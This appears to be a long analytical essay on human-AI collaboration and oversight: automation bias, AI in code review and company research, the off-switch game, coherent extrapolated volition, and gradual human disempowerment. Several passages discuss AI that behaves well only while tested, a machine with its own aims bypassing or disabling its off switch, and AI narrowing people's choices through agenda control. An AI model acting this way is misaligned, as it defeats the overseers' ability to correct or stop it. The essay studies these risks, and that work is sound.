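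Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different experiments. In results from October 2026, teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The second figure is lower than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, and excluding the experiments that differ most from the rest brings it closer to zero (g = −0.20). These results therefore don't show that teams have become worse.

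Fewer than a tenth of the 1,955 measurements in the newer analysis included the AI working alone. The rest show whether AI helps people, but not whether people help AI. Comparing teams with the better partner is also slightly unfair to the teams, because chance partly determines which partner scores higher in an experiment, and nobody knows beforehand which one will. But the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the models in it are probably weaker than those available in late 2026.

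Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This result fits the arithmetic of the flagged scans, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments may explain it. In 2024 they had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to settle whether dividing the work helps.

They divided their own work in a similar way. They wrote the selection criteria and planned the analysis, and AI agents searched 15,495 records, selected 420 papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which is too few to find rare errors, but checking everything would have removed most of the reason for using agents.

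### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Psychologists described it in pilots in the 1990s. A pilot may miss a fault because no warning light came on, or act on a false warning even though her other instruments contradict it. People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a machine's good advice because they dislike or distrust machines. Vaccaro and colleagues call these two mistakes overreliance and underreliance.

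A reviewer who accepts everything fixes no errors and spoils no right answers, so the number of correct scans stays at 95. Her review wastes time, and it is dangerous if the surgeon takes fewer precautions because he thinks someone has checked. But it cannot make the results worse than the machine's own. When a team does worse than the AI alone, as with the hotel reviews, people must have overruled the AI when it was right. Automation bias does harm when a person who would have been right accepts the machine's error.

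Better machines probably make the bias worse. A reviewer who has just seen 500 right answers in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be right, and she has had no recent practice at spotting a wrong one. Telling her to be more sceptical may not help unless she has some way to tell right answers from wrong ones, because she may just overturn more of both.

The evidence is mixed on whether explanations from the AI provide this. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, people improved more over working alone when the AI gave explanations, but they could have gained just as much by agreeing with the AI more often.

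### Reviewing software

Programmers now face this problem every day. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The officer measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company has accepted. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

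The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as written by AI. AI may not have caused all of the increase. The researchers' main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is that AI had multiplied output by about 1.46 by April 2026. Some of their other methods give a smaller average effect that could be due to chance.

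The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Human review also became more superficial. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved twice as many as before without commenting.

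A reviewer may approve a change without comment because of automation bias, because of haste, or because nothing looked wrong. The consequences should help distinguish these explanations, and so far they look mild. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If these measures captured all the consequences, the comments that reviewers no longer write would have prevented few serious errors.

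But these measures miss undiscovered security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. He and his colleagues claim only that there was no sudden drop in quality. Unlike most firms, the company also paid for unlimited use of AI tools. The gain in its older code was too small to distinguish from chance.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large multinational software company and 2,590 usable responses to a survey in July and August 2026. Of those who answered a question about how their reviewing had changed, 71 per cent said it had shifted towards matters such as the design and purpose of the code, and 14 per cent disagreed. More than half said they now spent more effort checking that a change solved the right problem. AI had taken over much of the search for small defects,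 and reviewers were moving to questions they thought AI answered less well.

Developers who used AI to review code did not find it easier to keep up with the volume. The busiest reviewers may be the ones who turn to AI, so this doesn't show that AI review is useless. Developers found it helpful when authors had to check their own code before submitting it and when reviewers concentrated on the changes that mattered most. Concentrating on those changes is similar to the earlier example of the flagged scans.

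Half of the respondents said that code review had become less useful for learning new ways to write code, and 28 per cent disagreed. People become good reviewers partly by reviewing, so if they learn less from it, the next generation may be worse at finding a machine's errors just as those errors become harder to find. The survey recorded people's impressions of their own work, though, and only 9 per cent of those invited gave usable answers.

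Newman and colleagues report that the software company StrongDM forbids people to review its agents' code, while the Debian project's guidelines require human review of every change. StrongDM's rule makes sense if reviewers fix too little to justify the delay. But if reviewers had been fixing a lot, the rule would hide the evidence of that.

### Research inside the AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on how much of their research their own models do. The figures are self-reported, and both companies sell the models.

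OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company has built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. This ratio is a poor measure of results, because an agent can work for a day and achieve nothing.

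The figure for tasks that would take a person four to eight hours is more informative. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of those that agents completed successfully. OpenAI takes this to mean that agents still need a lot of human steering. But some of those interventions may have been unnecessary, and others may have hindered agents that succeeded anyway. To measure the human contribution, the company would have to run the same tasks again without intervention. It also used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded, and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

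OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to release a system. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what its agents wrote. Junior researchers' role may be less secure. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at the company, said he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*.

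Anthropic rates its research work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, Claude "leads": it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic placed 26 per cent of its AI research and development at this level in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It placed none of the work it measured at the highest level, at which a model would find a problem, solve it and put the solution into use on its own.

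The ratings come from Claude. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them under 542 headings, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT Home. Claude investigated how staff and models carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. If Claude tends to overestimate its own part, the index is too high. A constant bias would distort the rise since February less than it distorts the 26 per cent figure.

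Surveying staff may be no better. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's employee survey was weak evidence because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed. People are also bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview increased their output about fourfold, according to gentic.news. Yet Anthropic said in its August risk report that research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

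Both could be true because of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process that does not speed up limits how much faster the whole can get. If AI did four-fifths of a project instantly, the remaining fifth would take as long as before, so the project could be at most five times faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become such a bottleneck at Anthropic. If research overall is less than twice as fast, the parts that now hold it up take more than half as long as the whole process used to. Some of that time is people's work, and some is waiting for experiments to run.

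People can be a bottleneck without adding anything, like a reviewer who approves everything after a week's delay. Anthropic's monitoring of its agents shows how small the human part can become when machines sort the work first. Mint reports that automatic systems flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week for a closer look, and that people see about 50 of them. The sorting alone determines whether those 50 include the serious cases.

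### Open-ended research

Outside researchers have tested how an AI agent does research without human direction. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with internet access, $3,000 to spend on model use, and further credit for running experiments. It could not look up the answers, because they were not yet public. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if they were reviewing for the conference.

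They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, but not because of the technical work. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The organisers stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of technical errors.

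The agents failed at deciding what to do. They began with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own initial ideas, but dropped the most ambitious of them after tests too small to be conclusive. One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but committed to a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

Other AI systems reviewed the agents' drafts and found many of the faults that the human experts later complained about, but they listed fatal flaws alongside trivial ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have started again. A supervisor who had told the agents on the second day that their data were too limited might have saved both projects. This is a guess, because Kirgis and colleagues did not test it.

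Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the two questions, so the failure was probably not specific to Claude. The failure is compatible with OpenAI's claim to have an automated intern, because an intern gets a well-defined task and somebody else decides whether the result is good.

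### Mathematics

In mathematics, machines can also do much of the checking. If someone writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a small program can verify every step. It makes so few mistakes that a mathematician who rechecked the steps would add almost nothing.

A mathematician can still contribute by checking the statement of the theorem. Whoever translated it into Lean, person or machine, may have accidentally written conditions that no object can satisfy. The theorem is then true and Lean accepts the proof, but the theorem applies to nothing. Only someone who knows what the theorem was supposed to mean will notice. An AI could learn to look for such mistakes too, but the more of the translation it does, the more the result depends on whether it understood the question.

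When a proof exists only in ordinary mathematical prose, experts have to read it, and machines can write proofs faster than experts can read them. Like the software reviewers, mathematicians then have to choose which results to spend time on. A program that checks proofs doesn't help them choose, because it passes uninteresting theorems as easily as important ones.

### Whether the human part is shrinking

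AI is improving at most of the work that anyone has measured. In 2024, AI systems given the code and data could reproduce the results of about a fifth of the published papers in a benchmark called CORE-Bench. Fifteen months later they had nearly mastered it, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share of Anthropic's research led by Claude rose from less than 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months. OpenAI reports that its agents generally became more successful at several levels of difficulty between January and July 2026.

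People have kept their advantage longer in judging what to try next, but there are signs that this is changing too. Anthropic compared the next steps that researchers chose during their work with those its models proposed. According to gentic.news, the best model's choice was better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. This is again a company's account of its own product, and Kirgis and colleagues found that a newer model than the November one was poor at such decisions when it had to make them repeatedly for days.

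Even at 64 per cent, the researcher's choice was at least as good in about a third of cases. A team that knew which cases those were would do better than either partner alone. The amateurs who won the 2005 chess tournament had this kind of knowledge about their programs, but it lost its value as the programs improved. The same will probably happen in research wherever machines can learn from results that eventually show how good a decision was. It may happen slowly, because research results take months to appear and are often open to dispute.

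According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks it is on a path where AI makes staff far more productive and people keep control of the direction, but it also considers it possible that AI will develop its own successors. None of the measurements from 2026 identifies a task at which people will always be able to improve a machine's work. The best candidates are tasks in which the person knows something the machine can learn only from them, such as how much pain a patient would accept for another year of life. In those tasks, the person helps set the aim as well as check the work.

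## Whether machines need people to set their aims

A machine could predict the effects of every treatment better than any doctor and still be unable to determine which one a patient should have. One drug might give her another year of life with constant nausea, and another eight good months. Medical skill can establish how likely each outcome is, but which is better depends on what she cares about.

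### Skill and aims

A machine's skill at reaching aims is largely independent of which aims it pursues. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis. For example, a programmer who reversed the scoring in a chess program would get one that tries to lose, with the same skill as before. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) gives the example of an AI that learns to make people smile and ends up filling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The AI would need great engineering skill to do this, but that skill would not help it recognise that the aim was a mistake.

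Skill and aims would be harder to separate if there were facts about right and wrong. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer points out that a superintelligence would then be more likely than people to discover what it ought to do. But it might not act on what it discovered. And the right thing might turn out to be, in his example, to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of lizards. People would still have to decide whether they were willing to accept that.

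A machine's aims therefore have to come from somewhere, but people might supply them only once, or without noticing. Those who think people will have to keep directing machines give four arguments, about knowledge, choice, trust and responsibility.

### Scattered knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because much of the necessary knowledge consists of passing facts about particular times and places. For example, a shipping agent knows which steamer will sail half empty next week, but the ship would have left by the time a ministry found out. Knowledge of what people want is scattered in the same way, and their wants change. People may not even know what they want until they have to choose, as when a diner sees the menu and realizes she is tired of fish.

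However, machines may be able to infer most of this. Hayek's planner had to wait for statistics, but a machine in the diner's kitchen could detect that she had twice left her fish uneaten. Millions of copies of a machine could each look after one household and trade with one another at market prices, so the knowledge would not all have to be in one place. Hayek thought scattered knowledge should be used in this way.

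The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that any intelligent system is limited by what it can learn from observation and experiment. The blogger Scott Alexander replies that each generation of AI has been better than the last at nearly everything, and that he knows of no convincing reason for this to stop just before human level. This is a good answer to doubts about AI's skill, but even a very intelligent machine needs some evidence about the diner, which comes from her.

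Conitzer considers a machine that surpasses people intellectually but has no access to what being human is like. He compares it to an expert on colour who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and doesn't know what it is like to see red. People could tell such a machine something it could not work out for itself. He raises this only as a possibility, and adds that people might be able to provide enough of this information in advance.

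Because knowledge is scattered among people, they have a lasting but small role as a source of information. A patient, for example, may only have to say how bad the nausea is or wear a sensor.

### Preferences that come from choosing

Sometimes a person has no preference yet for a machine to infer. Suppose a school-leaver is equally drawn to nursing and music. If she trains as a nurse, she will come to care about her patients, and if she joins an orchestra, she will come to care about her playing. Either way she will be glad of her choice. A perfect scan of her brain today would not show which she prefers, because she doesn't yet prefer either.

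Yudkowsky thinks this may be true of humanity as a whole. He wants a superintelligence to leave the options open and wait where the future depends on decisions people have not yet made. He also doubts that a single theory will settle all moral questions, and expects people to find the answers "the hard way, by making the decision".

The school-leaver may want to choose her career herself, and a machine can't do that for her, just as it can't produce a ceiling painted by a human. If only her later contentment mattered, a machine could make the decision. It could enrol her in nursing today if it knew she would choose nursing, or toss a coin if it couldn't predict her choice, since she will be content with either career. But people often care about making such choices themselves, and few would let a machine choose their spouse even if it could correctly predict whom they would marry.

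Even if she chooses for herself, the machine may strongly influence her choice. If it decides which careers she hears about and describes one of them more warmly, it may be directing her more than she directs it. The argument also covers only decisions that change the person making them, and choosing a water pump for a hospital rarely does that.

### Checking a machine that may have the wrong aims

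A machine is aligned if it has the aims its makers or users intend. Even if machines can infer what people want, people may not know whether a particular machine has inferred it correctly or is pursuing it. Until they know, they have a reason to check what it does and to keep the power to stop it.

People no longer need to check a machine once it has proved itself. Yudkowsky's rule is that people should trust no part of a system until they have seen it work better than they do. Someone with a new accountant may check the first few tax returns line by line and then stop. Machines could also do much of the checking, though people would first have to check those machines.

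Verification could take a very long time, or never finish. A machine might behave well only while people are testing it, and testers can't test for dangers they haven't thought of. In one of Conitzer's stories, ants have aligned humans with their interests, and the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten a colony. The humans therefore breed anteaters on vast farms and release them next to the ants. The ants would be better off without humans, but they have no concept of a farm and could not understand the problem even if someone explained it.

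If superintelligence were as far beyond people as people are beyond ants, people could never finish checking it. But their checks would do little good, because they would not recognise a mistake when they saw one. The fraction of errors fixed, in the reviewer's condition, would be close to zero. Conitzer suspects that many alignment researchers have less extreme machines in mind, whose reasoning people could follow with effort and help. The case for human checking is strongest for those machines.

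Insisting that people understand everything a machine does would also prevent it from helping in ways they can't understand. In another of Conitzer's stories, the humans may take only actions that ants can recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony but are not allowed to use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

### Someone to answer for the result

Patients can sue a surgeon who makes a serious mistake, and he may lose his licence. A machine has no licence to lose and no money of its own to pay damages, so someone else must answer for what it does. People who have to answer for a decision usually want to control it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation as reasons why doctors won't simply hand their decisions over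 to ChatGPT.

But someone can be responsible for a decision without making it. An employer can be liable for a driver's accident, and a company that runs medical machines could likewise be liable for their mistakes. If the law instead made a doctor sign off on decisions she could not judge, patients would have someone to blame, but their treatment would be no better.

Responsibility therefore still gives people a role in directing machines, but a less direct one. A company that pays for accidents will want to limit the risks its machines take, and so will its insurer. Legislators can also change who is responsible for what, and they would have a reason to do so if unsupervised machines clearly harmed fewer patients than supervised ones. Some people believe that humans have a right to rule regardless of how well machines would do it.

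### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models mathematically when a machine should consult a person. It starts from the premise that a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to avoid being switched off. Stuart Russell, one of the researchers, gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it has been switched off.

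In the game, a machine is considering an act that may be good or bad for a person. The machine's only aim is to benefit her, but it isn't sure what she wants. It can act without asking, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or tell her its plan and wait for her to either allow the act or switch the machine off.

Suppose the act is worth +10 to her with probability p and −10 otherwise. She can usually tell which, but 10 per cent of the time she makes the wrong decision. The expected values are

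acting alone = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

asking = 0.9 × 10p − 0.1 × 10(1 − p) = 10p − 1

The last column of the table shows what asking would be worth if she never made a mistake.

| Probability that the act is good (p) | Acting alone | Asking her | Asking someone who never errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 8.5 | 9.5 |

At p = 0.6, the machine more than doubles the expected value by asking her, because she stops most of the bad acts. At p = 0.95, asking lowers the expected value, because there are few bad acts to stop and blocking good acts does more harm than stopping bad ones does good. Asking and acting without asking are equal at p = 0.9, where the machine's chance of being wrong is the same as hers. If p is below 0.1, the machine does best to switch itself off.

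This is the reviewer's condition again, but here the machine does the calculation, and its result determines whether the person gets to review anything.

If a bad act is worth −1,000 instead of −10, acting alone at p = 0.95 is worth −40.5 and asking is worth about +3.6. The machine should then ask unless it is about 99.9 per cent sure that the act is good. People who make mistakes can therefore still be useful to a very reliable machine if its rare errors are disastrous and they can recognise those errors.

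Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person never errs, asking her is never worse than the alternatives, and is better if the machine thinks the act could be either good or bad. If she does err, a machine that is certain enough will bypass her. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. It is clear what the car should do, and the toddler would be a poor judge of whether something had gone wrong, so showing the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

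For a machine whose estimate of the act's value follows a bell curve, they derive the formula

Δ = σ² × E[s] − |μ| × P(C)

Here Δ is the advantage of asking over the best alternative, μ is the act's expected value and σ² is the variance of the machine's estimate. The term s measures how sharply the person's chance of allowing the act rises with its value, and E[s] is its average. P(C) is the probability that she overrules what the machine would have done on its own. The first part of the formula is what she contributes by responding to the act's real value. It grows with the machine's uncertainty and is zero if her decisions are unrelated to that value. The second part is the loss if her overruling were random.

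### What the game takes for granted

The +10 in the example is a benefit to the person. If the machine instead had its own aim, and the act was worth +10 to that aim whatever it did to her, acting alone would always yield 10, and asking would yield less whenever she might refuse. Her veto would be only an obstacle, however unsure the machine was about her wishes. The game therefore describes how a machine would behave if its makers had already succeeded in making her benefit its aim, and it can't show that machines will defer to people.

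The machine must also judge its uncertainty correctly. If it estimates p at 0.95 when p is really 0.6, it acts alone and achieves 2 instead of the 5 it could have achieved by asking. If it makes the opposite mistake, it asks and achieves 8.5 instead of 9. Overconfidence loses six times as much as excessive doubt in this example, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that too much doubt makes a machine less useful, especially when it has many options. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same need to balance the two.

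In the game, the machine can learn what the person wants only from her decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider this an important limitation. If the machine could also learn it from another source, such as her diary, it might disable the switch, read the diary and then decide for itself.

The game also ends after one act. A machine that asked her about each of a hundred similar acts would learn from her answers, and once it was more than 90 per cent sure that the next act was good, it would have no reason to ask. Human input stays valuable only where the machine remains unsure, for example because the situation is new, the person's tastes have changed or she has yet to form a preference.

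### Coherent extrapolated volition

Under Yudkowsky's proposal, people would give the AI only one instruction, at the start. He introduces the proposal with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B, so giving Fred box A would do what he asked but wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts.

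The proposal applies this to everyone. A superintelligence would work out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we want to be and had grown up further together. It would then act where these wishes agree. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he is doing so to protect others. If the machine could examine Fred's mind, it might find that he is acting out of hatred, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would later be horrified. The wish it worked out for him would then not include the murder.

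Yudkowsky names three things that make such a conclusion less reliable.

- Spread: the prediction could come out in many different ways.
- Muddle: the person's wishes contradict each other, like those of someone who would complain whether or not he got a banana.
- Distance: the conclusion would be hard to explain to the person as he is now.

The greater these are, the less the machine should act on its prediction, and it should need stronger agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. A strong, settled wish held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled wish held by 60 per cent, so the machine would not simply count votes. In a late revision, Yudkowsky left open whether these rules belonged in the first instruction.

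That instruction would be to carry out the procedure, and the result could then replace the procedure with a constitution, a different machine or nothing at all. Yudkowsky prefers this to giving a machine a list of moral principles, because the programmers might get the principles wrong. Slavery once seemed normal to many people, and some present customs may look as bad to later generations. Luke Muehlhauser and Helm say the aims need to be right early because a self-improving AI might become so powerful that nobody could stop it from pursuing the wrong ones.

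Yudkowsky believes that humanity would stay in charge of its own destiny, because the machine would be acting on people's own wishes. Yet a man who gets what a wiser version of himself would have wanted, over his own protests, is not directing his life in the ordinary sense. Yudkowsky agrees that people should not override each other in this way. If someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, his decision should stand, because people are bad at predicting what a wiser version of someone else would want and too inclined to interfere in each other's lives. He makes an exception for very powerful machines, since a machine that obeyed a foolish wish could kill the person who made the wish.

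People would still have some influence. The programmers would choose how the procedure starts, and different starting points might lead to different futures. The machine would also wait for decisions that people had not yet made. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But even a good future might horrify the judge. Yudkowsky suggests that most American abolitionists in 1800, if shown the year 2000, would have recoiled at interracial marriage. The Last Judge would face the same choice as the human in the off-switch game, with the highest possible stakes and a considerable chance of making a mistake.

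Conitzer doubts that the procedure would always have an answer. In one of his stories, a council of humans tries to determine whether ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light. The ants would have to change to understand the question, so there may be no fact about what they would want. The council might end up relying on its own view of what is good for ants. Yudkowsky's measure of distance offers some protection, since the machine would seldom act on wishes that people could not understand. But predicting those wishes would still be difficult. Yudkowsky calls that step "something complicated", and he wrote that he might scrap the whole idea within a year.

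### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep directing AI for the foreseeable future. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet and describe it as a tool that people can and should control. They expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do, limiting what they may do and monitoring the results.

In their guide to the essay, they argue that AI does good or harm when people use it, not when a laboratory develops it, so people can intervene at many points. Many limits on an AI's power also lie outside it, in laws, organisations and physical equipment, and it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

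Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this isn't particularly hard. A bank does something similar when it requires two employees to open the vault, so that it doesn't have to rely on the honesty of either. Eric Drexler is more cautious in *AI Options, not ‘Optimism’*. He thinks structured workflows could steer even superintelligent capabilities, but only if people find ways to extend the workflows to that level.

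In his reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Alexander disputes six of their claims, including that control is enough without alignment, that advanced AI will spread slowly, and that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies.

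Narayanan and Kapoor think Alexander's reply mostly fails to address their argument. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if AI improves quickly, so they would not treat a better model as evidence against their view. They admit they should have been clearer about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to it, and that even if it happened, the outside limits would keep it from producing superintelligence. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement. Claude's growing part in Anthropic's research falls well short of that, since people still supervise the work, but it makes the concession more important than when they wrote it.

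They later joined some of their opponents, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, in writing *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk (November 2025). The opponents expect AI to transform the world within a decade, with progress accelerating once AI automates AI research. According to an abstract of the article, Kapoor (2025) and his co-authors nevertheless agree that alignment is unsolved, that training alone cannot make AI safe, and that people should prevent AI from controlling critical systems on its own. The disagreement has continued, and in May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) wrote in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that the fundamental question is whether AI is normal.

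Narayanan and Kapoor say their thesis is as much a prescription as a prediction. People will stay in control if they insist on it, and this could be true even if machines could set aims well without them. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to describe chief executives who leave most or all of a company's big decisions to AI. Such an executive could still overrule the AI, but after some years she might no longer know enough to do so sensibly, and her shareholders might object if she tried.

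## What happens to people's power when they are no longer needed

People often have influence because someone depends on them. A government funded by income tax needs people to work, an army needs soldiers who will follow orders, and a factory owner has nothing to sell if the staff walk out. If machines did the work, generated the tax revenue and carried the weapons, people could no longer exert influence by refusing to cooperate.

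Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could gradually and permanently lose their influence in this way, without an AI revolt. They distinguish the influence people exert deliberately, such as by voting or boycotting a company, from the influence people have without trying, because economies, cultures and states have always needed human work and thought. They think this second kind is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

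People gain influence when they can withhold something that others can't take by force or get elsewhere. Being needed doesn't guarantee influence, since slaveholders needed the labor of enslaved people but took it by force. Machines that can do every task would give others another way to get any work people withheld.

### The economy, culture and the state

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to workers. Firms therefore mostly make what people want, and people can pay for it because firms need their work. If labour's share of income falls towards zero, wages will no longer give people this influence over what firms make.

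Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people live comfortably on investments or state payments, but they account for a shrinking part of an economy that mostly builds computing infrastructure for purposes that don't interest them. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and firms stop maintaining the supply chains that people need to survive. The change could begin before machines are good enough to replace anyone. If students and firms expect AI to do accountancy in ten years, students have little reason to study it and firms have little reason to train them.

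The argument about culture compares ideas to organisms that have always needed human hosts. Ideas can spread even if they harm people, but a belief that led its followers to stop growing food would die out with them. If machines wrote, spread and read most of what circulates, an idea could flourish even while the people who held it did badly. An early example is Sydney, an emotionally volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their texts became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. This suggests that machines can carry a cultural pattern, but because Sydney did little harm, it doesn't support the claim that such patterns will come to harm people.

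States have depended on people to pay taxes, provide security and administer the law. Rulers who needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can apply a harsh law leniently. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken all these restraints. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

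People could lose influence over decisions that they still formally make. Benjamin Boudreaux and Alvin Moon of the research organisation RAND have modelled several ways this could happen, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (July 2026). Boudreaux considers what they call agenda control the most subtle. For example, an AI might narrow 40 possible hospital sites to three before a council votes. The councillors vote freely but never learn about the other 37. Boudreaux suggests tracking trends such as how often people override an AI's recommendations and how long they have to decide.

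Even so, taking advice from a machine does not always disempower people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, counts deference as disempowering only if the person ends up with, for example, a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that are not really her own.

### How each weakens the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and public opinion can influence each other in harmful ways, so people cannot count on the state to restrain the economy or on public opinion to restrain the state. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its wealth to influence both legislation and attitudes to smoking.

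Attempts to protect people's power in one area can also weaken it in another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on the state instead of on employers, and the state no longer needs them as it once did. If the state protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read. Giving voters more direct control over the state would make it more vulnerable to whoever shapes their opinions.

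*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the decline in people's power starts with culture, because culture gives people the values they use to govern everything else. It claims that recommendation algorithms have already shifted election results, but the work it cites dates from 2014, and researchers can't easily separate an algorithm's effect from everything else that influences voters.

All three systems serve people fairly well to begin with, so the same connections could also keep them that way. The argument therefore depends on something making each system serve people less well. Kulveit and colleagues think the main cause would be competition.

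### How competition removes people

CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (October 2026) describes an imaginary hammer manufacturer that can buy robots and AI agents that work faster than its staff. Suppose two such firms start with equal capital and both buy the robots, but only one keeps its human managers. Its managers take a week over decisions that an AI makes in a minute, so its capital grows by 10 per cent a year while its rival's grows by 15 per cent. After 20 years the rival has 71 per cent of their combined capital, and after 50 years it has 90 per cent. This can happen even if nobody wants human managers to disappear, as long as investors prefer the higher return.

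Countries are in a similar position if they think a rival's army or economy will pull ahead. The process may also look harmless for a long time, because, as *Who's in Charge?* points out, people will probably compete with other people who use AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone.

If a law required every firm to keep human managers, neither hammer maker would have an advantage over the other, but a foreign competitor not bound by the law might have an advantage over both. Kulveit and colleagues warn that firms will try harder to get around a rule when it makes them give up more valuable opportunities, and that the strongest economies could end up in the countries whose people have the least power. They consider such rules mostly stopgaps. The example also assumes that human managers don't improve decisions enough to make up for the delay they cause. That may become true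 of pricing hammers before it becomes true of choosing what to research.

Competition displaces human managers more readily than human owners. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson points out that an owner can compete by keeping the business, letting AI run it unsupervised, and collecting the profits. Human owners might still come to hold a smaller share of wealth if they spent their profits while others reinvested everything, but they would remain rich for a long time.

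### States that live on oil

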